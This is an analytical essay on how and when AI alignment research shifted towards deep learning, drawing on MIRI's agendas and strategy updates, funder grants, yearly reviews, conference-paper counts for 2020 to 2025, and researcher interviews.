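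Half the team was three people: Jessica Taylor, who led the programme, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. All three had joined in 2015, according to a Q&A that MIRI (2016) held on the EA Forum that October. There Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, attributed the new agenda to new researchers with their own views, not to a change of strategy. The shift therefore came from hiring rather than from existing researchers changing their minds, and departures soon reversed it. The programme's researchers left for other projects in 2017, which MIRI gave as the main reason its spending that year differed from its plans. The organisation's general outlook had hardly changed. In its 2016 fundraising post, MIRI was still relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods that were more principled than existing machine learning.

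"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, also came out in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the July announcement of its own machine learning agenda, quotes the Google paper's focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". This is good evidence that some deep learning researchers had taken up safety by mid-2016, but not that theorists had taken up deep learning, since Amodei and Olah already worked on it. In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI said the Google paper had led it to spend less time on general outreach and more on collaborations with researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

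The July announcement also shows how keyword counts can miss relevant work. MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests", so a title search for "agent foundations" misses the original version. MIRI also gave "domesticity" as another name for "impact measures" and listed "avoiding negative side effects" from the Google paper as a similar problem.

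Paul Christiano argued in 2016 for "prosaic" alignment, the study of how to align advanced AI built with roughly today's methods. MIRI thanked him and Eliezer Yudkowsky for seeding many of the ideas in its May programme, so he was probably thinking about machine learning well before then. In the October session, Soares described an important disagreement with him over how hard alignment would be without a principled theory of how a system reasons. Both men considered this disagreement a central reason for their different priorities. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) lists write-ups of why MIRI and Christiano, by then at OpenAI, were still pursuing different research. Christiano's case shows that a researcher close to MIRI could favour machine learning in 2016, but it doesn't show how many others did.

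### MIRI's later accounts

MIRI's engineering work after 2017 led away from deep learning, so an analyst who counted its new engineers as evidence of a turn to deep learning would be wrong. In its 2018 update, MIRI described one of the work's main themes as a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Staff wrote much of the code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. MIRI also warned that readers who weren't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory, two products of agent foundations, probably wouldn't like the new work either.

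Two years later, Soares conceded in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Progress had been too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. He wasn't sure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. The admission is credible because MIRI made it to its own donors.

Even so, MIRI's December 2020 update does not mark a turn to deep learning. MIRI expected its next projects to differ from the research popular elsewhere, and a clarification under the update explained that it was cutting back the 2017 projects, not agent foundations. In 2023 it adopted policy and communications as objectives alongside research, and MIRI (2024) expected both to take priority over research from then on. A theory organisation can therefore drop out of a count of theory research without ever being included in a count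 of deep learning research.

Individual researchers at MIRI also pursued their own research directions. Evan Hubinger's biggest public project of 2020 compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, which he described as the leading prosaic ones. A single label for the whole organisation would misclassify his work. MIRI also warned that its public output was unrepresentative of its research, most of which it kept private.

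### Yearly reviews of the field

The closest thing to a running record is a series of yearly reviews of alignment research, written for people deciding where to donate. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of the series on LessWrong to 2016, and the same reviewer was still writing them for 2021.

Hindsight affects these reviews less than it affects tags, because the reviewer wrote each one soon after the work came out. One person's judgement is also probably more consistent than that of hundreds of taggers. An analyst could classify the papers in each review by topic to get a yearly series that starts in the year of AlphaGo and ends after GPT-3.

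The series would still reflect the reviewer's purpose and opinions. The reviewer compared each organisation's output with its budget, which suits charities better than company teams or researchers working alone, and thought MIRI's 2016 move towards machine learning was a mistake. That opinion is evidence that even close observers disagreed about the turn.

The reviews also leave out some theory. A reader pointed out that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside all of an agent's hypotheses. MIRI had named it one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. If the later reviews left out more theory than the earlier ones, a series based on them would show theory declining too early or too fast.

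### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) is the only source of yearly shares for separate kinds of safety research. It is mainly about how AI safety research treats anti-Blackness, and the shares are in an appendix.

The study used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers came from ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics. The model first picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. In a second pass with longer instructions, it kept the 2,182 for which safety was at least a joint main goal and gave each a main subfield. The instructions were the same for every year, which removes one common source of false trends. A second model assigned the same subfield group to 85% of a sample of safety and ethics papers, but the study doesn't report agreement by year.

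The published shares and totals are enough to work out the approximate number of papers in each group:

| Group | Share in 2020 | Papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Everything else | 9% | 3 | 7% | about 90 |
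| All safety papers | 100% | 34 | 100% | 1,282 |

The number of agent foundations papers went from six in 2020 to eight in 2025, with 23 in the four years between, or about six a year. Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell because the total grew 38-fold. At its 2020 share, it would have had about 226 papers in 2025.

The size of the fall also depends on the denominator. The total number of accepted papers nearly tripled, and agent foundations' share of them fell by only a little more than half, from about 0.09% to 0.04%. With so few papers on agent foundations, even that smaller fall could be due to chance.

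The study notes that its 2020 shares are unstable. Only six of that year's 34 papers were on agent foundations, so a 95% interval for the share runs from about 8% to 34%. The fall to 0.6% is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The samples for the next two years are also small, with 126 safety papers in total.

Growth elsewhere explains nearly all of the fall in share, but it doesn't rule out a change of interest. By 2025 there were over a thousand more safety papers a year, and hardly any of the additional papers were on agent foundations. Newcomers to these conferences clearly preferred other subjects. Finding out whether the people who wrote the six theory papers in 2020 also changed direction would require following their later work.

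Theorists also publish in places the study excludes, which include workshops, journals, preprints and forums. MIRI's infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, a new way of describing agents, came out largely as series of forum posts, and another of its 2020 results appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. When MIRI's researchers did go to conferences, they often chose ones outside the study's ten, such as TARK, which covers the theory of rationality and knowledge. LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism tag alone has 74 posts, twice the 37 agent foundations papers that the ten conferences accepted in six years. The comparison is rough, but it shows how little of the theory reaches these conferences. The exclusions don't explain the fall over time, though, unless theorists increasingly avoided conferences between 2020 and 2025.

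The rise of the robustness group is partly due to how the study defines its categories. The study counts attacks on language models as safety research but puts the robustness of narrow vision models in a separate class. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore enter the safety count without changing subject much.

The combined share of the table's first two rows, interpretability and the robustness group, is the most useful number for dating the turn to deep learning, because both consist mostly of work on trained models. That share rose from about 74% of safety papers in 2020 to 93% in 2025, so most of the turn at these conferences had already happened before the series began. The later rise of red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, was mainly a change within research on trained models.

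### From fifteen months to nine and a half years

The table shows how widely the lag can vary, even with only two reference events and two indicators. It uses the month when MIRI advertised for machine learning interns and the award date of the grants that followed Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals.

| Indicator | From the ImageNet result (October 2012) | From AlphaGo's public announcement (January 2016) |
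|---|---|---|
| MIRI's advertisement, April 2017 | 4 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Open Philanthropy's grants, April 2022 | 9 years 6 months | 6 years 3 months |

Measured from the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, the advertisement would come three years early and the grants almost two years late.

Another way to set the starting point is to use a change in the wider AI field instead of a single event. Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020), in *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, studied 37,464 AI articles on arXiv from 2007 to 2016. For each year they trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They then measured whether "deep" was closer to "rigorous" or to "neural":

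$$d_t = \log\frac{\cos(\text{deep}_t,\ \text{rigorous}_t)}{\cos(\text{deep}_t,\ \text{neural}_t)}$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two words' embeddings in year $t$, and a falling value means "deep" is moving towards "neural". The value fell over the decade, with a visible step in 2012. Zhu and colleagues connect the step to AlexNet, the network behind SuperVision's ImageNet win. But the contest results came out in October, too late to affect most of that year's papers. The step may reflect earlier progress in deep learning or noise in a single year's embeddings. Zhu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the series, which doesn't test for a step. The series supports a starting point of around 2012 for AI as a whole, but not a precise month.

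The five-year gap between the two indicators has several causes. MIRI dropped its 2017 plan within months, so a rule that requires a lasting change would reject the April 2017 date. Staff shortages and a months-long open call may have delayed the grants, and some of the funder's staff may have become interested years earlier.

Earlier grants don't fill the gap, because general support has no stated topic. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. The funder had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite strong reservations about their research agenda". An analyst who coded MIRI's grants as theory would see Open Philanthropy move towards agent foundations in 2017, although it had doubts about that research the year before.

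The turn appears at about 2017 in papers across databases because work on adversarial examples grew then, so the agreement with MIRI's advertisement is a coincidence. The conference papers are biased too, because machine learning conferences favour experiments on trained models. A comparable series of Alignment Forum posts would almost certainly contain more theory in 2020 and might show a later turn.

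MIRI's announcement of May 2016 and the co-authored paper of June 2016 both connect alignment researchers with machine learning, but the work was theoretical, so they are early signs of interest in learning systems, not of experiments with deep networks.

#### The case for a long lag

Deep learning's potential was visible from the ImageNet results in October 2012. More than two years later, the field's best-known theoretical group published an agenda in which no problem required a trained network. Its response in 2016 involved half the team, was mostly theoretical and ended the next year. From 2017 to 2020, its leaders worked mainly on an alternative to deep learning, which was producing all the progress. They gave up on that alternative more than eight years after the ImageNet results, and still didn't adopt deep learning. The field's largest funder didn't issue its call for deep learning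 projects until 2021. On this reading, almost all the quick responses were temporary, theoretical or made by newcomers.

#### The case for a short lag

A program that sorted photographs in 2012 gave alignment researchers little to study, and the 2014 agenda gave a reason for working on problems that didn't depend on any particular design. People moved fast once the evidence became stronger. The Future of Humanity Institute was already looking for machine learning skills in December 2015. Within six months of the AlphaGo announcement, MIRI had started its programme, one of its research associates had published with a DeepMind researcher, and a team led from Google Brain had set out an experimental agenda. By 2020, about three-quarters of safety papers at the main conferences were about trained models. On this reading, the 2022 grants were a late response to the change.

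The two cases differ mostly in who counts as part of the field. I think the short case is stronger if newcomers count, because the conference papers show that research on trained models was dominant before GPT-3 could have affected them much. The long case is stronger on how quickly the people already in the field in 2012 changed their minds, though nearly all of its evidence comes from MIRI and its largest funder.

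### Checking the counts against researchers' memories

Researchers could supply some of what the records leave out. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) shows one way to ask them, using natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team interviewed 26 researchers for about an hour each and asked which "paradigm shifts" they had seen and in which years, without defining the term. They then drew a timeline with the remembered periods in the lower half and yearly counts of citations and technical terms in the upper half.

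The interviews were the main evidence, and the counts were a "coherence check" on whether the changes people described had happened. For example, one participant recalled a time when everyone used the same base models. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model from 2018. This fits the participant's memory, although a paper can cite BERT without using it. Participants also gave reasons for the changes, which can't be learned from counts. Several said that researchers drifted towards the methods that shared software had made much easier to use.

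The check is not fully independent, because Gururaja and colleagues chose which papers and software to count from those the participants had named. The counts could therefore confirm that a method the participants remembered had become popular, but would miss an important one they had all forgotten.

Relying on participants' memories also has problems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during the interviews, which ran from November 2022 to May 2023, and participants often used them as points of comparison. Everyone interviewed had at least three publications in the area, and most had stayed and done well. One described colleagues from linguistics who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning. Those colleagues might have dated the shift differently or explained it less favorably.

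A version for alignment should include people who were in the field by 2012, people who joined later and theorists who have since left. Before showing them any chart, the interviewer could ask when each person first ran an experiment on a trained network and what prompted it. Dated emails, drafts or code would help correct their memories. The analyst should choose the topics to count before the interviews begin, so that the counts and the interviews can be checked against each other.

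MIRI's record shows why the dated material matters. In May 2016 MIRI attributed its interest in machine learning to several years of progress in deep learning, and in October Soares attributed the new agenda to new staff. Its 2017 strategy update cited AlphaGo as one reason for moving faster in the same direction. All three explanations could be true, but somebody interviewed today might remember only AlphaGo, and a lag based on that interview would be measured from the wrong event.
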